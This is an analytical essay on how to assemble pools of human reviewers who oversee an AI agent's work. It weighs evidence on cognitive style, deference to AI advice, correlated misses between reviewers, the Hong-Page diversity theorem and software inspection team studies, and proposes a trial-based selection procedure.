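*Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men*, from Northeastern Global News, describes a 2026 survey of about 3,000 Americans and Canadians that measured attitude toward risk in another way. Respondents chose between a certain $1,000 and an even chance of $2,000 or nothing, and those who took the certain money counted as risk-averse. Women were more likely than men to think the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, and the researchers identify risk aversion as one of two reasons. When the question guaranteed that AI would create jobs, men and women gave similar answers.

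These are opinions about AI in the economy, and a person can fear for their job and still approve an agent's code with little scrutiny. The lottery question also measures willingness to gamble money, while the GenderMag survey is mostly about unproven technology, so someone could be cautious on one and bold on the other.

### Willingness to use AI and to follow it

People who are more eager to use AI may also be more willing to believe it. Researchers have studied both tendencies, but rarely in the same people.

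*What Needs Attention?* (Choudhuri, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 238 developers at GitHub and Microsoft about the AI tools of early 2024, which are now outdated. It measured cognitive style with GenderMag questions and estimated how strongly each style was associated with intending to use AI at work. Developers one standard deviation higher in risk tolerance were 0.20 standard deviations higher in that intention. The figure was 0.14 for self-efficacy and 0.23 for enjoying technology for its own sake. Neither information processing nor learning style had a statistically significant association with intention. Trust in the tools had a stronger association than any style, at 0.49.

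In Choudhuri and colleagues' model, cognitive style and trust each lead separately to the intention to use AI. They did not test whether style affects trust, although some accounts of their work could give that impression. In the model, the quality of the tool's output is the main explanation for trust. An earlier version of the paper, from 2024, reports the same survey, so the two are not independent evidence.

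The result does bear on who becomes an overseer. If a company asks for volunteers to supervise AI agents, the first to respond will probably be people who already like using them. By these figures, such people tend to be confident and tolerant of risk. A pool of volunteers may therefore lean towards Tim's end before anyone has considered who is in it.

Francis Xavier, Hughes and Korunka (2026), in *Mindfulness, creative self-efficacy, and communal-agentic orientation in human–AI decision-making*, studied 549 professionals in the United Kingdom who divided up a budget, received input from an AI and could then revise their decision. Creative self-efficacy, or confidence in one's own creative ability, had no effect of its own on whether they revised it.

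Creative self-efficacy did affect how mindfulness related to revision. More mindful people tended to revise more often if their creative self-efficacy was low and less often if it was high, but neither trend was significant on its own, so this evidence is too weak to use in choosing reviewers. Creative self-efficacy is also not the same as confidence with computers. And the researchers counted any revision, so a person who moved away from a good recommendation scored the same as one who moved towards it.

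*Warning people about the risk of AI error* comes closer to reviewing, because participants classified samples with advice from a biased AI and the researchers could see when they accepted bad advice. In its second experiment, participants who accepted more bad advice also found the AI more helpful and were more willing to trust AI in health care. The correlation between accepting bad advice and trusting AI in health care was 0.35, so each accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other. Trust is an attitude towards AI, however, and not one of the five styles.

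The same experiment also shows why organisers shouldn't rely on reviewers' own accounts of their vigilance. Of the people warned that the AI could be wrong, 93% later said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of the others. Yet the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI had erred. A pool needs reviewers who can point to errors, which is much harder than saying they noticed some.

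### A mistake that most reviewers share

A mix of styles will add little to a pool of reviewers if something else leads them all to the same mistake. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, found such an influence among 1,339 teachers in Greece.

Each teacher saw a student's five answers, a list stating which were correct, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8, and in the lenient version, one was correct, so the fair grade was 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had proposed the grade and others that an algorithm had. The teachers then gave the grade they thought the work deserved.

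The outcome was the distance between the teacher's grade and the fair one. Anyone who simply accepted the 5 would be three points out.

| Version | Colleague's grade | AI's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh: fair grade 8, proposed grade 5 | 1.38 points out | 1.58 points out |
| Lenient: fair grade 2, proposed grade 5 | 1.93 points out | 1.81 points out |

In the harsh version, teachers stayed further from the fair grade when they believed an AI had proposed the 5. The difference in the table is about 14%. Goulas and colleagues emphasise the 22% difference they found after adjusting for factors such as each teacher's age, experience and usual leniency. In the lenient version, the difference could easily be due to chance.

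Most of the teachers' error had nothing to do with AI. Even when the harsh grade supposedly came from a colleague, their error was nearly half what it would have been if they had accepted the grade unchanged. The error was larger in the lenient version, whoever had supposedly done the grading. The teachers apparently treated the 5 as a starting point and did not move far enough from it.

They did not have to find anything either, because the list already showed which answers were right. Of the four points at which style could matter, these teachers failed at the last, after they had read the evidence or at least had it in front of them. Real grading is harder, and Goulas and colleagues point out that ambiguity, time pressure and tiredness could make teachers rely more on the AI or, alternatively, on their own judgement.

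In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026), Megalokonomou offers an explanation for why people would defer to a harsh AI and not to a lenient one: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The evidence is mixed. Teachers rated human graders as more able than the algorithm whether it was harsh or lenient, though the gap was smaller when it was harsh. They gave these ratings after deciding on a grade, so some may have been justifying that decision.

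The closest result to one about style concerns confidence with technology. Among teachers who rated their own technological literacy highly, the AI label added 0.49 points to the error in the harsh version. Among the rest, the effect was small and could have been zero. Monash Business School presents confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. Goulas and colleagues are more cautious, warning that the estimates for some of the groups they compared overlap. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another even if the groups don't reliably differ. The cutoff was also 4 on a scale from −5 to 5, so the "less confident" half included many teachers who considered themselves quite capable.

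If the difference is real, adding less confident teachers to the pool would help a little by diluting the extra deference to AI. But it would not remove the pull of the proposed grade, which also affected teachers who thought a colleague had set it. If ten teachers all start from the proposed 5 and move only halfway to the fair grade of 8, their average is 6.5, and adding a hundred more who do the same would not change that. Hiding the proposed grade until the teachers have given their own would be a more direct remedy, whatever their styles.

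Unlike the teachers, the radiologists studied by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* gave AI predictions too little weight. The predictions did not improve their performance on average, but information about the patient's context did. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent, as though the two could not be wrong for the same reason. An organiser would therefore need to find out whether a group of reviewers trusts AI too much or too little before trying to correct them, because a warning against trusting it too much could help the teachers but make the radiologists worse.

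### More flaws or different flaws

None of these studies both measured reviewers' cognitive styles and recorded which flaws in an AI's work each person found. The teacher experiment included AI errors, but only one per teacher, and it measured self-rated technological literacy instead of cognitive style. The spreadsheet experiments used ten seeded faults and properly measured self-efficacy, but they involved no AI, and their results are about how many faults people fixed.

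The number of faults each person fixes does not show whether two people complement each other. In the 2006 experiment, the average participant fixed about six of the ten bugs. Two people who each fix six might fix the same six, so that the second adds nothing, or they might overlap on only two and fix all ten between them.

To tell these cases apart, researchers need a grid with a row for each reviewer and a column for each flaw. Beckwith and colleagues could have made one, because they saved every participant's final spreadsheet. The invented figures below show two patterns that might appear in such a grid for the billing agent.

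| | Finds missing refunds | Finds month-end error |
|---|---|---|
| **Some reviewers find more** | | |
| Comprehensive | 60% | 50% |
| Selective | 40% | 30% |
| **Reviewers find different flaws** | | |
| Comprehensive | 60% | 20% |
| Selective | 20% | 60% |

If the first pattern were true, the organiser should choose only comprehensive reviewers. Mixing the two styles would help only under the second pattern. A study that reported only the total number of flaws found would suggest the opposite, because it would show a difference between the styles only under the first pattern.

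Two flaws would not establish the second pattern, though. Selective reviewers might catch the month-end error because it happened to leave a trace near the top of the log, not because their style suits that kind of error. A convincing experiment would include several omissions and several errors like the month-end one, place them at different points in the log, and compare reviewers of similar skill.

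## Calculating what a mixed pool can gain

Suppose the organiser of a pool had a reliable grid showing how often comprehensive and selective reviewers find each flaw in the billing agent's work. From those figures alone, the organiser could calculate what a mixed pair would find and compare it with what a pair who share a style would find.

### How often two reviewers miss the same flaw

Take a single flaw, which Karim misses with probability a and Ingrid with probability b. If they work separately, they both miss it with probability a × b. Some flaws are harder than others, so a and b change from flaw to flaw, and the chance that both reviewers miss a flaw picked at random is the average of a × b over all the flaws. A standard identity splits that average into two parts:

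P(both miss) = (average of a) × (average of b) + covariance of a and b

The covariance shows whether the two reviewers find the same flaws hard. It is calculated by multiplying a's difference from its average by b's difference from its own for each flaw, then averaging the results. It is positive if Karim and Ingrid tend to miss the same flaws, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

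If two reviewers have exactly the same style, a and b are equal for every flaw, so their covariance is the variance of a. This is zero if every flaw is equally hard and positive otherwise. Such reviewers will therefore almost always share more misses than expected from their average miss rates, even if they have had no contact.

This reasoning comes from software engineers who hoped that separately written versions of a program would rarely fail together. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) gives a theory of why such versions do fail together. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the theory to teams that use different methods, where one team's hard cases may be easy for the other. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood,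 Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the same mathematics to people looking for faults in a single program, which is the application that suits a pool of reviewers.

### A worked example

Suppose two kinds of flaw are equally common. Type X reviewers find the first kind with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.1, while type Y reviewers have these probabilities reversed. Each reviewer finds 25% of flaws on average and misses 75%, so a calculation from the averages alone gives a miss rate of 56.25% (0.75 × 0.75) for any pair.

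| Pair | Predicted from averages | Covariance | Both miss | Pair finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and X | 56.25% | +2.25% | 58.5% | 41.5% |
| X and Y | 56.25% | −2.25% | 54% | 46% |

The advantage grows in a larger pool. Four Xs find 60.7% of the flaws, and two of each type find 70.8%. Replacing just one of the four Xs with a Y achieves most of that improvement, raising the share to 68.4%. An organiser who struggles to recruit one type of reviewer therefore doesn't need a perfect balance.

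But these reviewers differ a great deal, since each type is four times as likely as the other to find its own kind of flaw. If the probabilities were 0.3 and 0.2 instead of 0.4 and 0.1, two Xs would find 43.5% of the flaws and a mixed pair 44%. Reducing the difference between the probabilities to a third reduces the gain from mixing to a ninth. This is discouraging because the spreadsheet experiments found only a weak link between self-efficacy and the number of bugs people fixed.

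Littlewood and colleagues took figures for the formula from an earlier experiment in which computer science students had verified two simulated railway signalling programs, each with eight seeded faults. The analysis covered 27 students trained to check the code and 36 trained to test how the program behaved. Some faults in the second program were much easier for one group to find than for the other. Checkers missed one fault 15% of the time, while testers missed it 94% of the time. For another fault, the miss rates were 81% for checkers and 28% for testers.

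| Pair | Faults missed, first program | Faults missed, second program |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, predicted from averages | 19.4% | 21.7% |

The mixed pair does best on both programs. In the first, the covariance is slightly positive, so a mixed pair can do best even when its members' misses are somewhat correlated. But nobody in this experiment worked in pairs. The figures come from putting individual miss rates into the formula and assume that the two people would work separately.

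The students had also learned different methods, which is a bigger difference than one in questionnaire scores. Reading code and running it produce different evidence, whereas Karim and Ingrid have the same log and tools. Finding out whether differences in style have a similar effect requires measured gains from teams chosen for their styles.

### When mixing is the wrong choice

Skill can easily matter more than variety. Two reviewers who each have a 0.4 probability of finding a flaw of either kind will together find 64% of flaws, compared with 46% for an X and a Y. The organiser should choose the first pair even though their strengths are identical.

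A weak reviewer can also be a poor partner despite having the right strengths. Suppose the only available complement to X finds the first kind of flaw with probability 0.05 and the second with probability 0.2, half of Y's probabilities. The covariance is still negative, but the pair finds only 35.5% of flaws, so a second X would be better. A second X becomes the better choice once Y's probabilities fall by more than about a fifth.

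Littlewood and colleagues prove that if two Xs would do as well as two Ys, one of each will do at least as well as either pair. The proof uses the fact that (a − b)² is never negative, so the average of a × b can't exceed the midpoint between the averages of a² and b², which are the shared miss rates of the two same-style pairs. When those pairs aren't equally good, the mixed pair's shared miss rate still can't exceed that midpoint, but it may be higher than the better pair's.

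The best pair also depends on the proportions of the two kinds of flaw. In the X and Y example, a mixed pair is best only if the first kind makes up between 40% and 60% of the flaws. Above 60%, two Xs do better, and below 40%, two Ys do. But an organiser seldom knows the proportion in advance, which is a good reason to mix. An X and a Y find 46% of the flaws whatever the proportion is, while two Xs could find anywhere from 19% to 64%.

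Counting flaws equally can also mislead, because some do far more damage than others. Littlewood and colleagues distinguish finding many faults from making a program more reliable, since a fault that almost never causes a failure adds little risk. Suppose the two kinds of flaw are equally common but the first causes 90% of the failures. Fixing the flaws that two Xs find would then prevent 59.5% of failures, while fixing those the mixed pair finds would prevent 46%.

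To use the formula on new work, an organiser needs miss rates for kinds of flaw, because the exact flaws from past reviews are unlikely to recur. Littlewood and colleagues tried this by sorting the railway faults into two classes. For an imagined program with equal numbers of each, they estimated that two testers would miss 19.2% of the faults and a mixed pair 19.4%, despite a negative covariance. But treating every fault in a class as equally hard makes pairs who use the same method look better than they are. For the original programs, it lowered the estimated miss rate for two testers from 30.6% to 24.5%, while the estimate for a mixed pair hardly changed. So if a mixed pair does better in a calculation like this, the result is fairly safe, and if it does slightly worse, it may still be the better pair.

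No mix of reviewers can catch a flaw that everyone has zero chance of seeing. If a tenth of the flaws are like that, no pool, however large, will find more than 90%. Adding reviewers does help with flaws that are very hard but possible to see. In the coding experiment, 8% of participants resolved the Conflicts flaw. If every reviewer had an 8% chance of finding it, a pool of nine would be slightly more likely than not to catch it.

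All these figures count a flaw as found if at least one reviewer reports it. A voting rule can reverse the result. If the organiser accepts only flaws that both members of a pair report, a pair of Xs yields 8.5% of the flaws, while an X and a Y yield only 4%.

### Reviewers already differ

Almost any pool of overseers, mixed or not, will produce varied reports. Usability researchers call this the evaluator effect. *The evaluator effect* (2003) reviews eleven studies in which several people looked for usability problems. Average agreement between two people evaluating the same system with the same method ranged from 5% to 65% across studies. The effect appeared among both novice and experienced evaluators, and for both cosmetic and severe problems.

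In Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, four evaluators watched the same four videotaped test sessions and found 93 problems between them. Of these problems, 46% were noticed by only one evaluator and 20% by all four. Each evaluator then chose the ten most severe problems from the full set, and no problem appeared on all four lists.

Reviewers who think alike can still agree on few of the flaws they find. If two identical reviewers each have a 50% chance of finding any flaw, then on average both find the same 25% of the flaws and together they find 75%, so they agree on a third of what they find. In the X and Y example, two Xs agree on 20% of what they find, and an X and a Y agree on 9%. Only the difference between those two figures is due to type. A study that reports little overlap between a comprehensive and a selective reviewer therefore also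 needs to report the overlap between two comprehensive reviewers and between two selective ones.

The 1998 figures also suggest that some problems were much easier to notice than others. The four evaluators must have found about half of the 93 problems each, on average. If every problem had been equally easy to notice, all four evaluators would have found about 7% of them, and only one would have found about 27%. Both actual figures were higher. Differences in difficulty make similar reviewers miss the same problems, so these evaluators may have shared more misses than their varied reports suggest. False alarms may also account for some of the problems that only one evaluator reported.

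Some of the disagreement may come from how reports are matched rather than from what people noticed. In a 2008 study of 50 novice evaluators, Hornbæk and Frøkjær found agreement of about 40%, but the evaluators and a group of independent experts disagreed fundamentally about which reports described the same problem. If Ingrid writes "bills cancelled charges" and another reviewer writes "wrong total in January", an organiser could count one flaw or two. Counting one flaw as two would make the pool look more varied than it is. Anyone comparing mixed and similar pools should have the reports matched by people who don't know which pool each report came from.

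### Hong and Page's theorem

People who argue for mixed groups often cite a stronger claim, that diversity can matter more than ability. Hong and Page made this claim in 2004 in a paper titled *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, which contains a theorem and a computer simulation. Both are about improving a solution to one problem. Neither involves finding flaws or uses human participants.

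This small example of how the Hong-Page theorem works is adapted from *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023). Four drafts of a plan have quality scores of 25, 50, 75 and 100. Each solver takes a draft and either improves it or leaves it alone.

| Starting draft | Solver 1 ends with | Solver 2 ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 50 | 50 | 75 |
| 75 | 100 | 75 |
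| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Solver 1 is better on average, scoring 75 against 68.75. But if Solver 1 starts with the worst draft, the draft stops improving at 50, and a hundred exact copies of Solver 1 would stop there too. If Solver 2 takes over, the draft reaches 75, and Solver 1 can then finish it.

The theorem covers any finite collection of solvers that meets four conditions. No solver may make a solution worse, and none may always reach the best one. Whenever a solution is not the best, some solver must be able to improve it. A single solver must have the highest average score. Hong and Page prove that if you draw solvers at random, with repeats, for some group size a random group will beat an equally large group of the top performers from a bigger random draw. The bigger draw contains so many copies of the best solver that the top performers are all copies of it.

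In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that the theorem is false as originally stated. If two solutions can have equal value, a solver can switch between them without improving, and the group may get stuck. Ruling out such ties repairs the theorem, but Thompson considers the repaired version trivial because it compares a group that always succeeds with copies of one solver who sometimes fails.

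Thompson also argues that the theorem cannot guide hiring, because it relies on copies of applicants, and real people can't be copied. With six applicants, the comparison might be between fifty workers drawn at random from those six and the best fifty from 10,000 such draws, who would all be copies of the same person. In practice, two people with similar skills can also divide up the work.

Hong and Page's simulation is closer to a real choice between groups. They arranged 2,000 random values in a circle and gave each solver three step lengths, such as 3, 8 and 2, to move around it in search of higher values. Over 50 trials, a group of ten randomly chosen solvers reached an average value of 94.5, and a group of the ten best individual solvers reached 92.6. The best solvers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

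Thompson reproduced this result but attributed it to randomness. The groups she made as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure did worse than the typical random group. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) have a convincing answer in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. The measure treats the steps 1, 2, 3 and the steps 3, 1, 2 as completely different because their order differs. When Grim and colleagues instead chose groups that covered as many step lengths as possible, those groups clearly beat random ones. An organiser can likewise check that reviewers cover different ways of finding flaws.

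Grim and colleagues also summarise two other replies to Thompson. Page argued in 2015 that one objection is easy to work around, and Kuehn argued in 2017 that the rest do little to undermine political theorists' use of the result. Romaniega disagrees, pointing out that under the theorem's assumptions a large enough random group will include the best solver and always reach the perfect answer unanimously, which few real groups do.

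The simulation's result also depends on the kind of problem. Because the values around the circle are random, a solver who does well on one circle has no advantage on the next. Grim and colleagues therefore regard the top performers as lucky rather than expert. When they made neighbouring values more alike, success on one problem did predict success on another. Beyond a certain degree of similarity, groups of the best individuals slightly outperformed random groups. Giving solvers a wider range of possible steps put the random groups ahead again. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (2022) concludes from its own replication that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

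Holman, Berger and colleagues (2018) note in *Diversity and Democracy* that these solvers always judge correctly whether the next step is an improvement. Reviewers don't always do so. Karim, for example, read the step with the failed test and decided that it didn't matter. A pool can look everywhere and still miss flaws if its members misjudge what they see.

Hong and Page's point that top scorers may be too alike is still relevant to choosing reviewers. Suppose an organiser tests applicants on ten seeded flaws, nine of which are of the first kind. Xs will score 37% on average and Ys 13%, so the top four will probably all be Xs. If the real work contains equal numbers of both kinds, those four will find 60.7% of the flaws, while two Xs and two Ys would find 70.8%. The organiser could see what the Ys would add by testing applicants on enough flaws of each kind and scoring each kind separately.

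## Choosing reviewers with different styles

Testing every applicant on many flaws of each kind takes time, so an organiser may prefer to give applicants a style questionnaire and hope that people with different scores find different flaws. Researchers have tried this in software inspection, where several people read a document or some code, usually alone at first, and list what is wrong with it before anyone builds on it. The task resembles reading an AI agent's plan or log, although the inspections described here involved no AI.

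Miller and Yin (2004), in *A cognitive-based mechanism for constructing software inspection teams*, proposed choosing inspectors who process information in different ways. They argued that such a team will find the largest number of different flaws. They used the Myers-Briggs indicator to identify how people process information.

### Nineteen inspectors and 11,628 teams

A group at North Dakota State University used the 44-question Index of Learning Styles, described earlier, instead of the Myers-Briggs indicator. The group's first study, *An empirical study of the effect of learning styles* (Goswami and Walia, 2013), found that teams whose members had different learning styles were more effective and efficient than teams whose members had similar ones. Goswami and colleagues tested the idea on professionals in 2015.

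Nineteen developers at a software company inspected a 10-page requirements document, which sets out what a program must do. The program, Loan Arranger, bundles loans for sale to other financial institutions. Microsoft researchers had planted 30 realistic flaws in the document, including omissions, ambiguous wording and contradictions. After training with a checklist of flaw types, each developer had 60 minutes to read the document alone and report flaws. A researcher then checked the reports against the list of planted flaws and removed the false alarms.

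Goswami and colleagues formed every possible virtual team of two to ten developers by merging the members' lists of flaws, counting each flaw once however many members had reported it. The developers never met as teams. Nineteen people can form 171 pairs, 11,628 teams of five and 92,378 teams of ten.

A computer program ranked the teams by how much their members' styles differed. Bavanari (2012), in *Software Inspection Team Formation Based on the Learning Style of Individual Inspectors*, describes how such a program works:

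1. It turns the questionnaire answers into a smaller set of uncorrelated scores. The raw counts overlap, since anyone who gives eight sequential answers must give three global ones.
2. It groups inspectors with similar scores into clusters, making as many clusters as the team has places.
3. It estimates how firmly each inspector belongs to each cluster and uses this to order the teams from most dissimilar to most similar.

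The members of a five-person team can therefore come from one to five clusters. Teams from a single cluster found 13.42 of the 30 flaws on average, and teams from five clusters found 17.45, or 30% more. The average also rose with the number of clusters at the other team sizes, although some larger sizes had no single-cluster teams for comparison. No cluster had ten members, for example, so every team of ten included people from at least two clusters.

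### How much of the gap comes from style

The difference of four flaws is between the two extremes. Across all the teams of five, dissimilarity explained only 7.2% of the variation in flaws found. For other team sizes, the figure ranged from 0.4% for teams of ten to 8.5% for teams of seven. If dissimilarity and flaws found both follow a bell curve, an organiser who chose the more dissimilar of two random teams of five would pick the one that found more flaws about 59% of the time. For teams of ten, the figure would be about 52%.

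For teams of three, Goswami and colleagues report a correlation of 0.387 and say that dissimilarity explained 1.5% of the variation. One of these figures must be wrong, because a correlation of 0.387 implies 15%. Either the decimal point in the percentage is misplaced or the correlation should be about 0.12.

The p-values are a bigger problem. They are below 0.001 for every team size from three to ten, but the teams are not separate pieces of evidence because they are all drawn from the same 19 inspectors. Each inspector belongs to 3,060 of the 11,628 possible five-person teams, and two of these teams picked at random have an 83% chance of sharing at least one member. If one very good inspector happens to have an unusual style, that coincidence will show up in thousands of teams.

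The researchers could run a fairer test with their existing data by shuffling the 19 style profiles among the inspectors at random, ranking the teams again and measuring the new gap. After several thousand shuffles, they could see how often chance alone produces a gap of four flaws.

The clustering could also favour the mixed teams by accident. An inspector who is alone in a cluster belongs to every five-cluster team, so an excellent one would improve all those teams. A one-cluster team needs a cluster of at least five people, and 19 people can form at most three such clusters. A single weak cluster could therefore pull down the average for one-cluster teams.

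A small difference of roughly one and a half flaws per person could produce the whole gap, even if style had no effect on which flaws people found. If all the flaws were equally hard to find, five people who each found 3.4 would together find about 13.4, and five who each found 4.8 would find about 17.5.

There is some reason to suspect this, because style was mixed up with experience. The best-performing style group, five people with reflective, sensing and global preferences, found 6.4 flaws each on average, but they also had a lot of experience with requirements analysis. Goswami and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for experience. They could check by predicting each team's result from both its dissimilarity and the number of flaws its members found individually. If dissimilarity still helped to predict the result, the case for style would be stronger.

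The study also reports which styles found which kinds of flaw, and this is what an organiser would most like to know. Unfortunately, four of the eight style groups contained one person each. The group that found the most contradictions was one of them, so its result may reflect that person's skill or luck on the day. (The groups add up to 18 people, so one inspector is also missing.)

Because the researcher removed false alarms before merging the lists, the study shows only the recall of mixed teams. Their precision could have been better or worse than that of teams of similar reviewers.

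### Later studies by the same group

*Using Learning Styles to Staff and Improve Software Inspection Team Performance* (Goswami, Walia and Rathod, 2016) found that teams with mixed learning styles outperformed teams with similar styles in two industrial studies. *Using Eye Tracking to Investigate Reading Patterns and Learning Styles* (Goswami, Walia and colleagues, 2016) found the same with 13 inspectors whose eye movements were recorded. These results are encouraging, but the research teams overlapped and used the same concept of style. A replication by people with no stake in the method would be stronger evidence.

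The eye-tracking paper also recommends inspectors with a sequential style, because they looked more at the places where the flaws were. A manager who followed this advice would hire only sequential inspectors, which is hard to reconcile with the advice to mix styles. The recommendation also doesn't match the 2015 result, in which the best group had a global style.

A larger eye-tracking study makes it harder to see how these styles could affect what people find. In *Improving the Requirements Inspection Abilities of Computer Science Students*, Goswami, Walia and colleagues (2017) tracked the eye movements of 26 undergraduates and 13 graduate students as they inspected a 14-page document about a parking garage. Sequential and global styles were both well represented. About 82% of eye movements were linear among undergraduates and graduates alike, and the researchers saw this pattern whatever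 a student's style, although one would expect sequential readers to go through the text in order and global readers to jump around.

Goswami and colleagues suggest that the students read in order because the document consisted of ordinary paragraphs. An agent's log is also a sequence, so it might have the same effect. But the measure covered only the first reading of each page. Students often went back later to look something up, and their styles may have mattered more then.

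Students who looked more often at the places containing flaws found more of them. The researchers conclude that teachers should train students to concentrate on places where flaws are likely. But people also look again at something that seems wrong, so noticing a flaw may have caused the extra looking.

*Using Machine Learning and Graph Mining Approaches to Improve Software Requirements Quality* (Singh, 2019), from the same university, describes another way to choose inspectors. Singh explains that the earlier studies had found no learning style that consistently went with better individual performance, and that inspectors with the same style read differently depending on the document. Singh instead used eye movements and search behaviour from 39 inspectors to predict who would do well at finding each type of flaw.

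Given one inspector who did well and one who did not, the best models would rank the right one higher 79% of the time for omissions and 94% of the time for incorrect facts, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are probably too high. The document contained only two incorrect facts. Singh also blended the data of real inspectors to create artificial ones and added these before splitting the data for testing, so the models may have been tested on near copies of cases they were trained on. Some of the models for ambiguous wording also used the number of flaws an inspector had reported, which is partly what they were meant to predict. In any case, an organiser can count the flaws people find instead of using a model to predict who will do well.

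### Why mixed teams can make more errors

In some experiments, people with different styles did worse together. Aggarwal and Woolley (2013), in *Do you see what I see?*, gave 64 teams a building task in a laboratory and measured the two kinds of mental imagery described earlier, object and spatial visualisation. Teams with a greater mix of these styles agreed less about strategy, and teams that agreed less made more errors.

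People made these errors while creating something, whereas Goswami and colleagues counted errors that people detected in somebody else's work. Suppose Karim and Ingrid were writing the billing code together. Karim might record each refund as a negative charge, while Ingrid subtracts refunds when she calculates the balance. Either method works alone, but together they refund the member twice. If they were instead reviewing the code separately, they could disagree completely about where to look without doing any harm, and their disagreement might even help.

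A second laboratory study suggests why differences in style hinder people who have to work together. *The Impact of Cognitive Style Diversity on Implicit Learning in Teams* (2019) randomly assigned 337 people to 98 teams of two to five and gave them up to four hours of varied group tasks. Teams with a moderate mix of styles performed best. The researchers argue that a team with too little variety lacks some of the abilities it needs, while members of a very mixed team see the task so differently that they struggle to understand each other.

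The teams then played a game in which members could not talk. Each member chose a number from 0 to 40, and the lowest choice limited what the others could earn. If everyone chose 40, each earned 4,000 points, but if one person chose 0, anyone who had chosen 40 lost 800. Teams that had done better on the earlier tasks learned to coordinate faster.

In that game, one cautious player can spoil the result for everyone. Reviewers who work separately are in almost the opposite situation, because a flaw counts as found if even one of them reports it. The warning about very mixed teams therefore doesn't apply to reviewers while they search alone.

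It does apply if reviewers divide up the work or repair the flaws together. If Karim and Ingrid split the log between them, each may assume that the other is checking refunds. An organiser can avoid most of these problems by having everyone review separately and then giving the repairs to a few people who have agreed on a plan. The virtual teams in the inspection studies had none of these problems, so their results provide little evidence about mixed teams that meet.

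### Which differences between reviewers help

Reviewers can differ in ways other than style. Goyal, Stelmakh and colleagues (2024) compared several of these in *Causal Effect of Group Diversity on Redundancy and Coverage in Peer-Reviewing*, an analysis of the 4,991 papers submitted to a major machine learning conference in 2020. Two to four people reviewed each paper, at first without seeing each other's reviews.

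Goyal and colleagues compared pairs of reviewers who reviewed the same paper. Suppose reviewers A and B study different topics, while A and C study similar ones. If A and B's reviews cover more than A and C's, the paper can't be the reason, because both pairs reviewed it. They also adjusted for each reviewer's expertise and for the other differences between the pairs.

They used software to measure how many review criteria, such as originality and clarity, a pair of reviewers discussed, how much of the paper's summary their reviews touched on, and how much the two reviews overlapped. These measures don't show how many flaws the reviewers found, because a reviewer can discuss a paper's correctness at length and still miss the mistake in it.

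| How the two reviewers differed | Criteria discussed | Content covered | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research topic | No clear effect | More | Less |
| Seniority | Slightly more | No clear effect | Less |
| Publication network | Slightly more | No clear effect | Less |
| Organisation | No clear effect | No clear effect | Less |
| Part of the world | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

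Differences in topic had the largest benefit, raising the two measures of content covered by 0.11 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gains from differences in seniority and publication network were all below 0.01. Reviewers had different networks if they had never written a paper together and had no co-author in common. Pairs with different topics also seemed to discuss fewer criteria. The estimated loss was about as large as the gain in content, but it was too uncertain to count as a finding.

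Reviewers from different organisations wrote reviews that overlapped less, but their coverage was no broader. Someone who checked only for repetition could mistake this variety for better coverage, so an organiser should count how many different flaws a pool of reviewers finds.

By contrast, greater expertise in a paper's subject was associated with wider coverage and less overlap on every measure, which supports putting ability first. Goyal and colleagues did not measure cognitive style, so we can't tell from their results whether it makes a noticeable difference, as topic did, or none, as geography did.

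### A selection procedure

There is stronger evidence that reviewers' ability matters than that their style does, so an organiser should first decide who is good enough and then consider the mix of styles. For reviewers overseeing an AI agent, this could work as follows.

**In a short trial,** each applicant reviews the same agent log alone and under a time limit. The log contains several seeded flaws of each important kind. The organiser records which flaws each person finds and how many false alarms they raise.

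A trial is a better way to choose reviewers than looking at their qualifications. Goswami and colleagues cite earlier research at large software companies in which engineers with non-technical degrees found significantly more flaws in requirements than those with technical degrees. In the 2017 eye-tracking study, undergraduates slightly outperformed graduate students.

Applicants must meet a minimum recall and precision, whatever their style. In the earlier example with two types of reviewer, a partner with complementary strengths stopped being worthwhile when their detection probabilities fell by more than about a fifth. A minimum of 80% of the best applicant's recall is therefore a reasonable starting point, though the right figure depends on how much people's strengths differ.

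Once the strongest reviewer is chosen, the best partner is the person who catches the most flaws that reviewer missed. That person may not have the next-highest score. Here are four invented applicants who took a trial with ten omissions and ten calculation errors.

| Applicant | Style | Omissions found | Calculation errors found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karim | Comprehensive | 7 | 3 | 10 |
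| Petra | Comprehensive | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Ingrid | Selective | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Omar | Selective | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Karim has the highest total, so the floor is 8 and Omar is excluded. If these scores reflect people's true chances of finding each kind of flaw, Karim and Ingrid would together find about 15.1 of 20 similar flaws, Karim and Petra 13.5, and Karim and Omar 13.1. Omar has a different style from Karim and complementary strengths, but he is a worse choice than Petra, who resembles Karim in both respects.

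When applicants' trial scores differ by only one or two flaws, the organiser can choose the applicant whose full style scores are furthest from those of the reviewers already in the pool. A trial with 20 flaws is too rough a measure for such a small difference to decide who gets the job. If the flaws are equally hard, someone who finds 45% of them in the long run could easily score anything from 5 to 13. The scores for each kind of flaw are even less certain.

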